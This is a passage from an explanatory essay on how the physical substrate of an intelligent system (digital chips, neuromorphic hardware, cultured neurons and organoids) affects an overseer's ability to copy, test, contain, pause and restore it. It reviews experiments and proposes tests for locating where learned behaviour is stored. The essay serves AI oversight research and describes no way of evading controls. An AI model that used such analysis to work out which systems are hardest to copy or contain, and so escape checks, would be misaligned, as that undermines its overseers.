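# Does the computing substrate change how controllable an intelligent system is?

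## The three kinds of substrate and what an overseer needs from them

A computing substrate is the physical material that carries out a computation. Nearly all artificial intelligence runs on digital transistors. Engineers also build neuromorphic chips, which are modelled on the brain, and a handful of laboratories and companies compute with living neurons grown on electrodes. The substrate affects what the person responsible for an intelligent system can do with it. For example, they can duplicate a digital system by copying a file, but nobody has an equivalent procedure for a dish of neurons.

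Controllability here means how far an overseer can test, understand, contain, stop and correct a system. In control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, the word means only that some sequence of inputs can drive a system from any state to any other. A system can meet that definition even if its overseer has no idea why it acts as it does.

Controlling an intelligent system involves several separate tasks, and the same physical property of a substrate can help with one and hinder another. Living neurons, for example, are hard to copy, so a thief cannot easily duplicate a trained culture, but neither can an overseer who wants a copy for testing. The three categories of substrate are also broad, and some neuromorphic chips have more in common with an ordinary processor than with other neuromorphic chips.

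An overseer needs to be able to:

- copy the system, so that tests can run on a duplicate while the original stays untouched
- keep pace with it, which means checking its behaviour at least as fast as it acts
- read its internal state, by measuring what is going on inside it
- explain that state, by working out which internal activity causes which behaviour
- contain it, so that neither the system nor what it has learned leaves the operator's custody
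- pause it without destroying it
- restore it to an earlier state after something has gone wrong

The difficulty of each task depends largely on where and in what form the system stores its weights, which are the numbers or physical connection strengths that hold what it has learned.

### Digital chips

On an ordinary digital chip, the weights are exact numbers in a file. A language model with a hundred billion weights is a list of that many numbers, each a fixed string of bits, and a program that combines them with an input. Two data centres that load the same file hold exactly the same weights. Their outputs can still differ slightly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers and because many models choose words partly at random. An overseer can trace both effects and, with some effort, remove them.

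The file is portable because of the instruction set architecture, which specifies the operations a processor can carry out. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) describes it as the boundary between software and hardware. Compilers translate programs into these operations, and manufacturers can implement the operations however they like. An old program therefore still runs on a newer chip that is faster or has a quite different internal design.

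This portability requires extra energy. Most digital computers keep memory and processor apart, so the weights have to be moved from storage to working memory to the processor. Ororbia and Friston (2023) write in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between off-chip memory and a processor takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on those data. Much neuromorphic hardware is meant to avoid this transfer.

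### Neuromorphic hardware

Neuromorphic chips place memory next to the computing circuits or make the memory itself do the computing. Many are also event-driven, meaning a circuit does nothing until it receives a brief signal called a spike. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) separates chips with digital cores from chips with analog ones, and this is the distinction that matters most to an overseer.

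Intel's Loihi 2 is digital. According to *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), one chip supports up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections across 128 cores. Each core has up to 128 kilobytes of memory for connections. This memory is SRAM, which ordinary processors also use, so the weights are still exact bits. IBM's NorthPole is also digital. It keeps a network's weights in memory on the chip and runs networks trained elsewhere.

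Oversight also depends on where training happens. Patel and colleagues describe off-chip learning, in which engineers train a network on conventional computers and then transfer the weights to the neuromorphic device, so the overseer has a master copy of the weights. In on-chip learning, which Loihi 2 supports, the hardware changes its own weights while in use, often by a local rule such as strengthening a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Once the weights change, the master copy is out of date, and the overseer can get a current one only by reading the new weights out of the chip.

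Analog designs hold values as physical quantities. A common one is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. A memristor is a component whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) depends on the currents that have passed through it before. To multiply an input by the weights, the chip applies the input as voltages V<sub>i</sub> to the rows and measures the current on each column:

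I<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> G<sub>ij</sub> V<sub>i</sub>

Here the weight G<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance at the crossing of row i and column j. Multiplication follows from Ohm's law, and the shared wire adds the resulting currents, so no weight has to move. But because G<sub>ij</sub> is a property of a small piece of material, writing a value to it is approximate, reading it adds noise, and it can drift afterwards. Patel and colleagues identify the reliability of components, especially memristors, as a remaining bottleneck.

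BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, is part analog and part digital. Analog circuits imitate the neurons, while the connection weights are stored as low-precision digital numbers. An operator can copy the weights exactly to a second chip, but that chip may behave somewhat differently because no two sets of analog neuron circuits are quite alike.

Self-assembled nanowire networks differ even more from a digital chip. Silver wires far thinner than a hair settle into a random mesh, and the junctions between them change conductance in response to local voltage or current. Nobody designs the wiring, so the maker has no map of it. A crossbar's manufacturer at least knows where every weight sits, even if its value is uncertain.

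### Living neural computers

A living neural computer connects living neurons to digital equipment that stimulates them and reads their activity. The neurons may form a neuronal culture, which is a flat layer, or an organoid, which is a small three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue grown from stem cells.

Organoids come closer to the structure of a brain. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) describes organoids from Johns Hopkins University that are less than half a millimetre across and contain fewer than 100,000 cells, at a density similar to that of living brain tissue. Other groups have grown organoids of 3 to 5 millimetres and kept them for more than a year. Smirnova and colleagues see the density and layering as advantages over flat cultures for computing. For an overseer, they are partly a disadvantage. A flat layer rests directly on its electrodes,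 but much of an organoid is out of their reach unless the electrodes wrap around the tissue or enter it.

The best-documented commercial device is the CL1, from the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that technicians turn cells from a small blood or skin sample into stem cells, from which they can generate neurons indefinitely. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, describes the later steps. The researchers froze young neurons in liquid nitrogen, thawed them when needed and placed them on a coated chip, in some cases over a bed of brain support cells called astrocytes. The cultures matured for 60 days before any experiment began.

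The chip carries a microelectrode array, a grid of electrodes that both stimulates the neurons and records from them. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) report that the CL1 they used has 64 electrodes on 8 square millimetres, 60 of them usable for interaction. Each electrode therefore has to cover thousands of neurons.

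The life support around the chip consists of waste filtration, temperature control, gas mixing and pumps, according to Kagan in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. Cortical Labs advertises that the unit keeps neurons alive for up to six months. The unit does not always do this automatically. In three of the four groups of cultures that Zhou and colleagues used, staff changed the liquid by hand every day and the CL1 served as a small incubator. The same paper reports a median power draw of 22.7 watts for keeping the cells alive and communicating with them, measured across 67 units over two days.

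The remaining part, the software, is entirely conventional. It runs on the unit and can present the neurons with a simulated world. A Python library from Cortical Labs lets users record activity, deliver stimulation and run closed loops, in which the program responds to the cells' activity with new stimulation. A digital encoder turns task information into stimulation, and a digital decoder turns neural activity into actions. For instance, Schottlender and colleagues shrank pictures of handwritten digits to 4 by 4 pixels, assigned the pixels to 16 electrodes and encoded brightness in properties of the pulses, such as their timing. Their decoder turned the neurons' spikes into a guess at the digit.

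Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as a composition of functions, which in simplified form is

y<sub>t</sub> = d(b<sub>t</sub>(e(x<sub>t</sub>)))

where x<sub>t</sub> is the task information at time t, e the encoder, b<sub>t</sub> the neurons, d the decoder and y<sub>t</sub> the action. The encoder and decoder are programs with parameters in a file, and an overseer can handle them like any other software. Only b carries a time index, because the neurons' response changes with stimulation, with their own past activity and even spontaneously, without any input. A "living" computer is thus a mixed system, and its overseer has to find out which part holds the learned behaviour before deciding what copying or restoring it would involve.

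On 6 August 2026 the medical school of the National University of Singapore, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed more than 80 guests live neural activity in a rack of 20 CL1 units. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it the world's first independently operated, biologically integrated server rack. The announcement lists drug discovery, robotics and fraud detection as areas of interest, but includes no task that the rack has performed. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, points out that the announcement also gives no energy figures, although lower energy use is the main argument for the project. Cortical Labs says a unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000 watts. Twenty units would use only about 500 watts, so the rack figure presumably includes other equipment or assumes more units.

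Sources disagree on how many neurons a unit contains. The most direct evidence is the laboratory protocol of Zhou and colleagues, who seeded 200,000 neurons per chip in their mixed cultures, half cortical and half hippocampal. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* also gives 200,000. Schottlender and colleagues give about 800,000, and IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. Scientific American reports that 200,000 neurons took part in a demonstration with the video game Doom and that a unit "can house" about 800,000. Most likely, 800,000 is a unit's capacity and 200,000 is the number used in particular experiments. If so, the Singapore rack may hold anywhere from 4 to 16 million neurons. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper also led by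 Schottlender, gives about 8 million per unit. This is exactly ten times the later paper's figure and is probably an error in the exponent.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in a 2022 paper on a learning method, the forward-forward algorithm. He considered hardware whose connections and components vary between devices in ways nobody has measured. A network that learns on such a device adjusts its weights to that device's peculiarities. The weights are then useless on any other device, so the computation "dies with the hardware", as Kleiner quotes Hinton. An ordinary program is immortal by comparison because its owner can run it on a new machine when the old one fails.

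Mortal computation lacks the separation between software and hardware that an instruction set provides. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it can be built from a fixed set of reference operations, such as those in an instruction set, and mortal if no such set exists. Any machine that provides the reference operations can run an immortal computation, but there is no such guarantee for a mortal one.

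Kleiner also notes that Hinton's text can be read in two ways. Hinton may mean that the computation is an ordinary one whose details an outside programmer does not fully know, or that it depends on physical properties outside the standard model of computing. Kleiner does not say so, but if the obstacle is only missing knowledge, better measurement could in principle make a mortal system copyable.

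Ororbia and Friston justify the loss by saying that mortal computing saves a great deal of energy and makes the hardware cheaper to produce. They concede that such programs may be brittle, and that their knowledge and behaviour are lost when the device fails. Hinton also points out that mortal systems cannot pool what they learn by exchanging weights, as copies of a digital model can.

Silicon systems can be mortal too, to varying degrees. An analog crossbar whose weights were loaded from a file is hardly mortal, because the file survives the chip. It becomes mortal to the extent that it keeps learning on its own and comes to depend on its own physical irregularities. Loihi 2 can learn on the chip without becoming mortal, because its weights remain digital. A neuronal culture is the clearest case of mortal computation, because it has no file and no instruction set.

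### The capability gap

Systems built on these substrates differ greatly in what they can do. The most capable digital models do expert work in software engineering and mathematics, while neuronal cultures learn toy tasks. In the Doom demonstration, the neurons worked together with a standard learning algorithm, and the character they steered moved clumsily and died often. The cultures of Zhou and colleagues learned to move towards a target on a simulated 36-square grid.

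In the digit experiment, Schottlender and colleagues reached 95.6% accuracy when the culture had to tell a 0 from a 1, which a very simple digital program can do almost perfectly. With four digits, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The 95.6% was the best result from 55 sessions with that encoding method, all on a single culture. Each session of 1,000 pictures took about three hours, and the culture then rested for another three.

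Neuromorphic chips fall somewhere in between. A Loihi 2 chip has 120 million connections, while a large language model has hundreds of billions of weights. The network in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* stores at most 300 learned patterns. For digital neuromorphic designs, closing this gap is largely a matter of scale and investment. Analog designs would also have to control noise and drift as they grow.

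Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the living machines as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology". Researchers can already test whether a trained culture can be copied, or stopped and restarted, because the answers depend mostly on the properties of cells. Even cultures that play Doom badly are suitable for these tests. But no highly capable living or analog system exists, so any claim about controlling one, including whether people could explain its behavior or contain it, is an extrapolation from much simpler devices.

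## Finding which part of the system has learned

A living neural computer can hold learned behaviour in its neurons, in its digital decoder, or in the settings that determine how the equipment stimulates the neurons. An overseer first needs to know where the behaviour is held, because a software backup preserves what the decoder has learned but not what the neurons have learned.

Experimenters have to keep some parts of the system fixed and test whether the others can account for a change in performance, because performance alone does not show which part has learned. In the Doom demonstration, for instance, nobody could tell from the screen whether the neurons or the learning algorithm working alongside them had improved.

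### An experiment in which only the neurons could change

Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment so that any learning during a trial had to happen in the neurons. In their chain y = d(b(e(x))), the encoder e and the decoder d keep the same parameters throughout the trial, and only the neurons' response b can change. In simplified form, they describe that change as

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = g(r<sub>t</sub>; θ<sub>t</sub>)

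where θ is the state of the culture, r is the feedback stimulation it receives, and g is whatever the biology does in response. The researchers do not model g in detail. Because a culture also changes spontaneously, a change in b may mean that it has learned the task or simply that it has drifted.

In the task, an agent searched a simulated grid of 6 by 6 squares for food that gave off a smell. At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. It earned 2 points for reaching the food and lost 0.2 for hitting a wall. For any other move it gained or lost a little, depending on whether the smell grew stronger. Its sensor detected only whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind.

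The encoder turned this report into a pulse rate. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses per second, for example, "left" became 4, "ahead" became 22 and "right or behind" became 40. In the later part of the study, the stimulating electrodes sat in the middle of the array and all delivered the same pulses at the same time. The decoder counted spikes in three surrounding regions, one for each action, and chose the action whose region was most active compared with its usual level. All three regions were equally far from the stimulating electrodes, so the neurons had to respond to different pulse rates with activity in different places. The equipment delivered regular bursts of pulses after a rewarded move and random ones after any other move.

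The researchers varied six stimulation settings, including the lowest and highest pulse rates and the strength and width of each pulse. This gave 1,296 combinations, which they tested on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours. They used 16 of the cultures to narrow the list to 64 combinations and the other 10 to narrow it to 12. The final 12 share a minimum rate of 4 pulses per second and a current of 2.5 microamperes, and differ only in maximum rate, pulse width and timing. These settings are also a product of the search, and they fit in a very short file. A laboratory that copied them would have the conditions under which cultures improved, but not a trained culture.

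Zhou and colleagues measured learning by "agreement", the share of steps in which the decoded action matched the direction the sensor had indicated. Guessing would give 0.33. The table shows agreement over five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes of rest between episodes.

| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by score | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
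| Bottom 1% by score | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Top 1%, decoder permuted | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

In the top group, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.53, and the whole of the net gain came in the last episode.

For the no-cells control, the researchers ran the game on chips that contained culture fluid but no neurons. Agreement stayed near 0.1, so electrical leakage from the stimulating to the recording electrodes cannot explain the result. Random choices would score 0.33, and the empty chips presumably did much worse because they gave the decoder few spikes to count. This control shows that the system needs living cells to play, but showing that the cells learned would take a comparison with living cells that cannot change their connections.

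For the permuted-decoder control, the researchers took the recordings from the top group and reassigned the three regions to different actions. The improvement disappeared when averaged over the five wrong assignments. However, agreement still rose from 0.33 to 0.41 under the one that swapped "left" and "right" but kept "forward" in place. Zhou and colleagues explain that the cultures had mainly become better at moving forward at the right moment.

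The recordings used in this control came from runs that had scored well with the true decoder, so a different decoder was likely to do worse on them whether or not the cells had learned. Recorded activity also cannot adapt to a new decoder. A more informative test would be to permute the decoder during live play and see whether fresh cultures learned the new assignment.

The decoder also varied somewhat. Its rule stayed the same, but the equipment remeasured each region's usual activity before every episode. Anyone repeating the test should try it with that baseline held fixed.

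### How much of the improvement selection could explain

The top 1% presumably refers to individual runs, because only 64 combinations of settings reached the second stage and 1% of 64 is less than one. If all five cultures in this part of the study ran each combination four times, there were 1,280 runs, and the top 1% contains only about 13. Zhou and colleagues picked these runs for their high scores and then measured the improvement in the same runs.

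Picking high scorers does not always create a false improvement. If a culture's performance varied randomly around a fixed level, the selection would raise all five episodes equally. But cultures drift, and selection combined with drift can produce a rise. Suppose that agreement in episode k is

a<sub>k</sub> = μ + s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>k</sub>

where μ is a fixed starting level and each s is an independent random step, equally likely to go up or down. Nothing learns in this model, and the average run stays at μ. Runs with a high total over five episodes, however, are mostly runs that happened to drift upwards. If the steps follow a bell curve of constant width, the fifth episode of these runs will on average lie three times as far above μ as the first. The lowest-scoring runs will drift downwards in the same way.

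The real data show the same broad pattern, with the top group rising and the bottom group falling. Zhou and colleagues interpret the fall as biological adaptation unrelated to the task. They report a highly significant difference between the two groups' slopes, but selection plus drift could also produce such a difference.

Some details fit the drift model less well. It predicts 70% of the rise by the third episode, but the real top group had gained nothing by the fourth. With so few runs, though, the late jump could itself be partly luck. The improvement also shrinks when the group is larger. Agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in the top 5% and from 0.35 to 0.42 in the top 10%. This would happen if only a few settings allow learning or if selection created much of the effect. The agreement figures cover only the top and bottom 10%, so they do not show whether the average run improved.

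The best answer to this objection is that learning reportedly occurred again when Zhou and colleagues applied the chosen settings to different cultures in different sessions. If they counted every run, selection could not explain the result. But they give no figures, and they do not say whether they again looked only at the best runs. The replication makes it more likely that the neurons learned something, but we can't tell how much. Until someone publishes results for all the runs on fresh cultures, the rise from 0.39 to 0.53 is better treated as an upper estimate.

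Zhou and colleagues also mention that a culture may have started a trial still affected by the previous one, because the rest between trials was two minutes, the same as between episodes. An overseer would have the same difficulty, because a culture's current behaviour may partly reflect an earlier task with quite different settings.

For comparison, the researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a digital neural network that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring. It had only eight units in its hidden layer and, like the cultures, learned from each experience only once. The researchers tried about 9,500 training configurations. After the same number of steps, the best cultures scored 18% higher than the best DQNs in a single long episode and 25% higher over five short ones. The DQNs needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With up to 200 times the original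 training, their scores levelled off at about 75% of the maximum possible.

The cultures may therefore learn this task from less experience, although the comparison again involves the highest scorers. Zhou and colleagues believe the cultures had not reached their limit after five episodes, but they did not train them for long enough to find out. An overseer might still prefer the DQN, because everything it has learned is in a file, even though it takes longer to learn.

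### DishBrain and the argument over sentience

Zhou and colleagues adapted their decoding and feedback from DishBrain, a system in which cultured neurons controlled the paddle in the video game Pong. Before DishBrain, other groups had connected cultures to simulated animals, robots and a flight simulator (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*). DishBrain made the approach widely known, and its designers tested the role of the cells in more ways than Zhou and colleagues did.

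For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues used neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture, and activity in other regions moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a brief, regular stimulus when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed. The researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle, the theory that living systems act to make their sensory input more predictable. If the theory applies to a dish of neurons, the cells should come to avoid activity that leads to a miss.

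The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen in 399 sessions. Both mouse and human cultures made longer rallies in the later period. Three control groups did not improve:

- chips with fluid but no cells
- living cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game
- a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle

In another test, cells that do not fire electrically did not improve either. Kagan and colleagues compared whole groups of sessions instead of picking the best scorers, which largely avoids the selection problem. The human cultures began worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a poor start. But by the later period, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group.

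A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One set of cultures received the usual stimuli after hits and misses. A second set received a silent pause instead, and for a third, the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. All three sets received information about the ball's position, but only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over a session. Twenty minutes of stimulation alone therefore does not make a living culture better at Pong. The experiment of Zhou and colleagues lacked this comparison. The gains did not build up over the three days of testing, so whatever the cells learned may have faded between days.

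The title's claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience" caused a dispute. Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty scientists objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to The Ethics Blog's summary, they argued that such terms misrepresent the findings and that the article oversold its importance. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a modest, technical sense common in theoretical biology, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. The Ethics Blog also describes a later letter by three neuroethicists, who warned that a technical definition does not stop readers from taking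 an everyday word in its everyday sense.

The critics have the better case on wording, because most people take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, and the Pong experiment didn't test for that. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". For an overseer, the experiment's controls matter much more than the word, because they are good evidence that the change took place in the cells, whether or not the article calls them sentient.

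### Systems in which the software was trained

In other living neural computers, researchers deliberately train the digital part. Many of these use reservoir computing. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* describes a reservoir as any physical system that turns an input into a rich pattern of activity and briefly retains information about recent inputs. A simple program called the readout learns to translate that pattern into an answer, so the reservoir does not have to learn.

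Brainoware, which Hongwei Cai and colleagues presented in 2023, used a brain organoid as the reservoir. In its speech-recognition task, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, translated the organoid's firing rates into an answer with 78% accuracy, according to the review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. A second review, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, reports that accuracy was about 51% before training and that connections within the organoid also changed. The regression and the organoid may therefore both have contributed to the improvement. To separate their effects, an experimenter could fit a new regression to the organoid's responses from before training and another to its responses from afterwards, using equal amounts of data. Any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the tissue.

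Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2026), in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, ran a check of this kind. They slid a touch sensor over each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. An encoder divided each recording into eight areas and turned the signal from each area into pulses for one of the eight electrodes under an organoid. A conventional program, a support vector machine, then learned to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode during the following half second.

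The program identified 57% to 67% of the letters from a single organoid's responses and 83% from the combined responses of three. Guessing would give about 4%. Liu and colleagues then removed the organoids and trained the same program directly on the stimulation pattern, and it identified 82%.

The encoder's output therefore contained nearly all the information needed to recognise the letters. A single organoid lost some of that information, but three together preserved it. Liu and colleagues state that they were studying encoding and decoding, and did not directly test whether organoids learn. The trained part of the system is an ordinary program, which an overseer can copy exactly. The copy would need the original organoids, because the program has adjusted to their particular responses. Alternatively, the overseer could discard the tissue and use the version of the program trained on the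 stimulation pattern.

Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still add something, because they made the system more resistant to noise. When the researchers disturbed half the channels with random noise, accuracy fell to 55% without organoids but stayed at 83% with three. The advantage was smaller for other disturbances. When some values were tripled, accuracy was 65% without organoids and 68% with three. But the researchers added the noise to the numbers that went into the program, after the organoids had responded, so the tissue did not filter out any of it. Three organoids supply three partly independent responses to each letter, so if noise spoils one, the program can rely on the others. A fairer comparison would use three separately disturbed copies of the stimulation pattern, which might be just as robust.

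### Freezing, removing and scrambling each part

An overseer can turn these controls into a general procedure by freezing, removing or scrambling one part of the system and checking whether the behaviour survives. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) give the clearest example of freezing in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*. They simulated a neuronal culture with 1,000 model neurons and 50,000 connections, which let them switch learning on and off.

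The simulated culture steered an agent that had to stay near the centre of a circle. Whenever the agent moved outwards, a separate training program chose a pattern of stimulation from a pool of 660. The program added copies of patterns that had helped and removed those that had made things worse. It was therefore learning too, and might have been responsible for the whole improvement.

Before training, Chao and colleagues calibrated the decoder so that the agent already moved towards the centre, and it succeeded 63% of the time. They then swapped the signals for two opposite quarters of the circle, and success fell to 10%. In 10 of 15 runs the system recovered, reaching an average of 54% after about an hour and a half. They repeated these ten runs with lasting changes to the model's connections switched off. Success was 6.2% after the swap and 6.4% at the end, so the training program could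 not restore the behaviour on its own.

They also replayed the stimulation from the successful runs to the same networks, regardless of what the agent was doing. Success rose only from 9% to 12%. Learning therefore required both a network that could change and training that responded to its behaviour.

With learning switched off, the agent still succeeded 68% of the time before the swap, because its initial skill came from the calibrated digital decoder. The skill it regained after the swap depended on changes in the network. An overseer who had tested the system only at the beginning would therefore have looked for the source of its later skill in the decoder instead of the network.

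In a living culture, an overseer can do the equivalent of switching learning off by applying a drug that prevents connections from changing. Chao and colleagues mention APV, which blocks a receptor involved in those changes. Such a drug may also alter how the neurons fire, so the overseer should first check that it leaves existing behaviour intact. The table lists the corresponding tests for every part of a living neural computer.

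| Part | Freeze | Remove or replace | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Block changes in their connections with a drug | Use an untrained culture, or connect the encoder's output directly to a decoder | Shuffle the recorded spikes between electrodes |
| Decoder | Hold its parameters and baselines constant | Use a simple fixed rule | Change which region stands for which action |
| Encoder and settings | Hold them constant | Use the settings from before training | Change which signal stands for which input |
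| Training program | Switch it off | Choose the stimulation at random | Replay stimulation from another session |

Freezing a part during training shows whether the system needs that part to learn a behaviour, but not where the behaviour is stored afterwards. A training program, for example, may be essential while the neurons learn and unnecessary once they have. The overseer should repeat the tests after training. If the behaviour continues when an untrained culture replaces the trained one, the software stores it. If the behaviour disappears with the untrained culture, but the trained culture still produces it when a simple fixed rule replaces the decoder, the neurons store it.

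Sometimes the behaviour will be lost whichever part is replaced. A decoder fitted to one culture may fail with any other, even if the original culture never learned anything, because no two cultures respond alike. The overseer can check this by fitting a new decoder to an untrained culture. If the new pair soon performs as well as the old one, the skill can be rebuilt from software and fresh cells, without the original neurons. If it doesn't, the overseer should assume that the trained culture contains something that isn't stored in any file.

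Experimenters have tried these tests only on toy tasks with one clear measure of success. By extrapolation, a highly capable hybrid might have many skills, some in the cells and some in the software, and each would need its own test.

It is best to start with tests on recordings, then use spare cultures trained in the same way, and test the original culture last. An overseer can shuffle recorded spikes or permute a decoder on stored data as often as necessary without affecting the culture. Live tests are more convincing, but the neurons may adapt to the scrambling and lose the behaviour being studied.

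## Copying the system

Scrambling or freezing part of a trained system can change it permanently, so an overseer would rather do it to a copy. A backup copy also protects against losing the original. Destructive tests, such as removing connections until a skill disappears, are practical only if another copy survives. An outside auditor can study a copy without touching the system the operator depends on.

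Copies also let the overseer run many trials from the same starting state, which helps to reveal rare faults. If a system completes n independent trials without a fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. Thousands of copies of a digital model can run these trials at the same time. In Schottlender and colleagues' digit experiment, the culture could complete about four sessions a day, so 3,000 sessions would take about two years. Cortical Labs advertises a culture lifespan of up to six months. Each session would also change the culture, so the next would start from a different state.

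Every running copy is one more system to supervise. A hundred copies that work all day produce a hundred days of behaviour to check, and each stored copy gives thieves another target. Copies also share flaws. If one misreads an instruction, the others probably will too, so agreement between copies is weak evidence that they are right.

### Digital copies

An overseer can copy a digital model's weights exactly and verify the copy, usually by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file changes. If an auditor's file has the same hash as the operator's, the two files almost certainly contain the same weights.

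A model that acts as an agent depends not only on its weights but also on its instructions, its notes from earlier work and the programs it can call. To reproduce an incident, an overseer has to copy all of these and replay whatever the agent received from outside, such as web pages that may have changed since.

Even with all this in place, two copies may give different answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score and usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. An operator can stop this randomness from making the copies differ by always taking the highest-scoring token or by giving both copies the same sequence of random numbers.

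Rounding causes a less obvious difference. Suppose a processor keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Servers commonly process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect how the processor splits up its sums. A model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Rounding changes each token's score only slightly, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

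Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition, whatever the size of the group, and by running both copies on the same type of chip with the same software. Fixed-order arithmetic is usually slower, so an operator may use it only for tests. Such tests are good enough for measuring how often a fault occurs. To investigate a particular incident, the overseer should rely on a stored record of the output, because a second run in the everyday configuration may not reproduce it.

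### How digital copies pool what they learn

Copies of a digital model can also learn from each other. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) describes thousands of identical agents that study different data and share the results by averaging. If N copies start with the weights w, and copy i changes them by Δ<sub>i</sub>, each copy then continues with

w<sub>new</sub> = w + (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> Δ<sub>i</sub>

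For example, one copy may raise the weight of a connection from 2.4 to 2.5 while a second leaves it at 2.4. After averaging, both have 2.45. Analog systems that have adapted to their own hardware cannot average their weights. A newer system has to imitate the outputs of an older one, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

In a June 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" and that people exchange about 10 bits a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, has 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. One exchange of weights carries as much information as 80 billion sentences, and a person speaking at 10 bits a second would need about 25,000 years to convey that much.

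He concludes that digital systems are "billions of times better" at sharing information. His own figures would support a larger number, since he also says they transfer trillions of bits a second, which is at least 100 billion times the human rate.

These ratios overstate the gap because they compare the lengths of messages, not how much the recipients learn from them. Suppose a copy reads a million tokens of text and uses it to compute a change to its weights. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify, so the whole text takes 17 million bits. The change to the weights is almost 500,000 times as long, but it cannot contain more information about the subject than the text did, so the copy could have sent the others the text instead.

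Exchanging weights mainly saves the copies computation, since each avoids studying material that another has already studied. A thousand copies can get through a body of data at most about a thousand times as fast as one, which is a large advantage but far less than a billionfold. A human sentence of 100 bits can also have a large effect, because the listener already knows so much. For example, "The bridge is closed" may change a whole day's plans. Hinton's comparison is stronger for skills that people cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle, because sentences convey very little of them.

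Averaging works only if the copies start from the same weights and merge before they drift far apart. Two networks that learned separately may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated units.

Pooling makes it easy for an overseer to spread a correction to every copy, but faults spread just as easily. Each merge leaves the copies with weights that nobody has tested, so it is sensible to record every merge and keep at least one tested copy out of the pool for comparison.

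### Writing trained weights to an analog chip

An analog chip can start from a file too. Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, describe the standard approach, in which engineers train a network in software and transfer its weights to the chip with a "program-and-verify" procedure. In outline, the equipment does the following for each weight:

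1. It converts the number into a target conductance. One scale factor often covers a whole array, so the largest weight determines how much of the available range is left for the others.
2. It applies a voltage pulse that moves the conductance towards the target.
3. It reads the conductance and compares it with the target.
4. It repeats the pulse and the reading until the remaining error is small enough.

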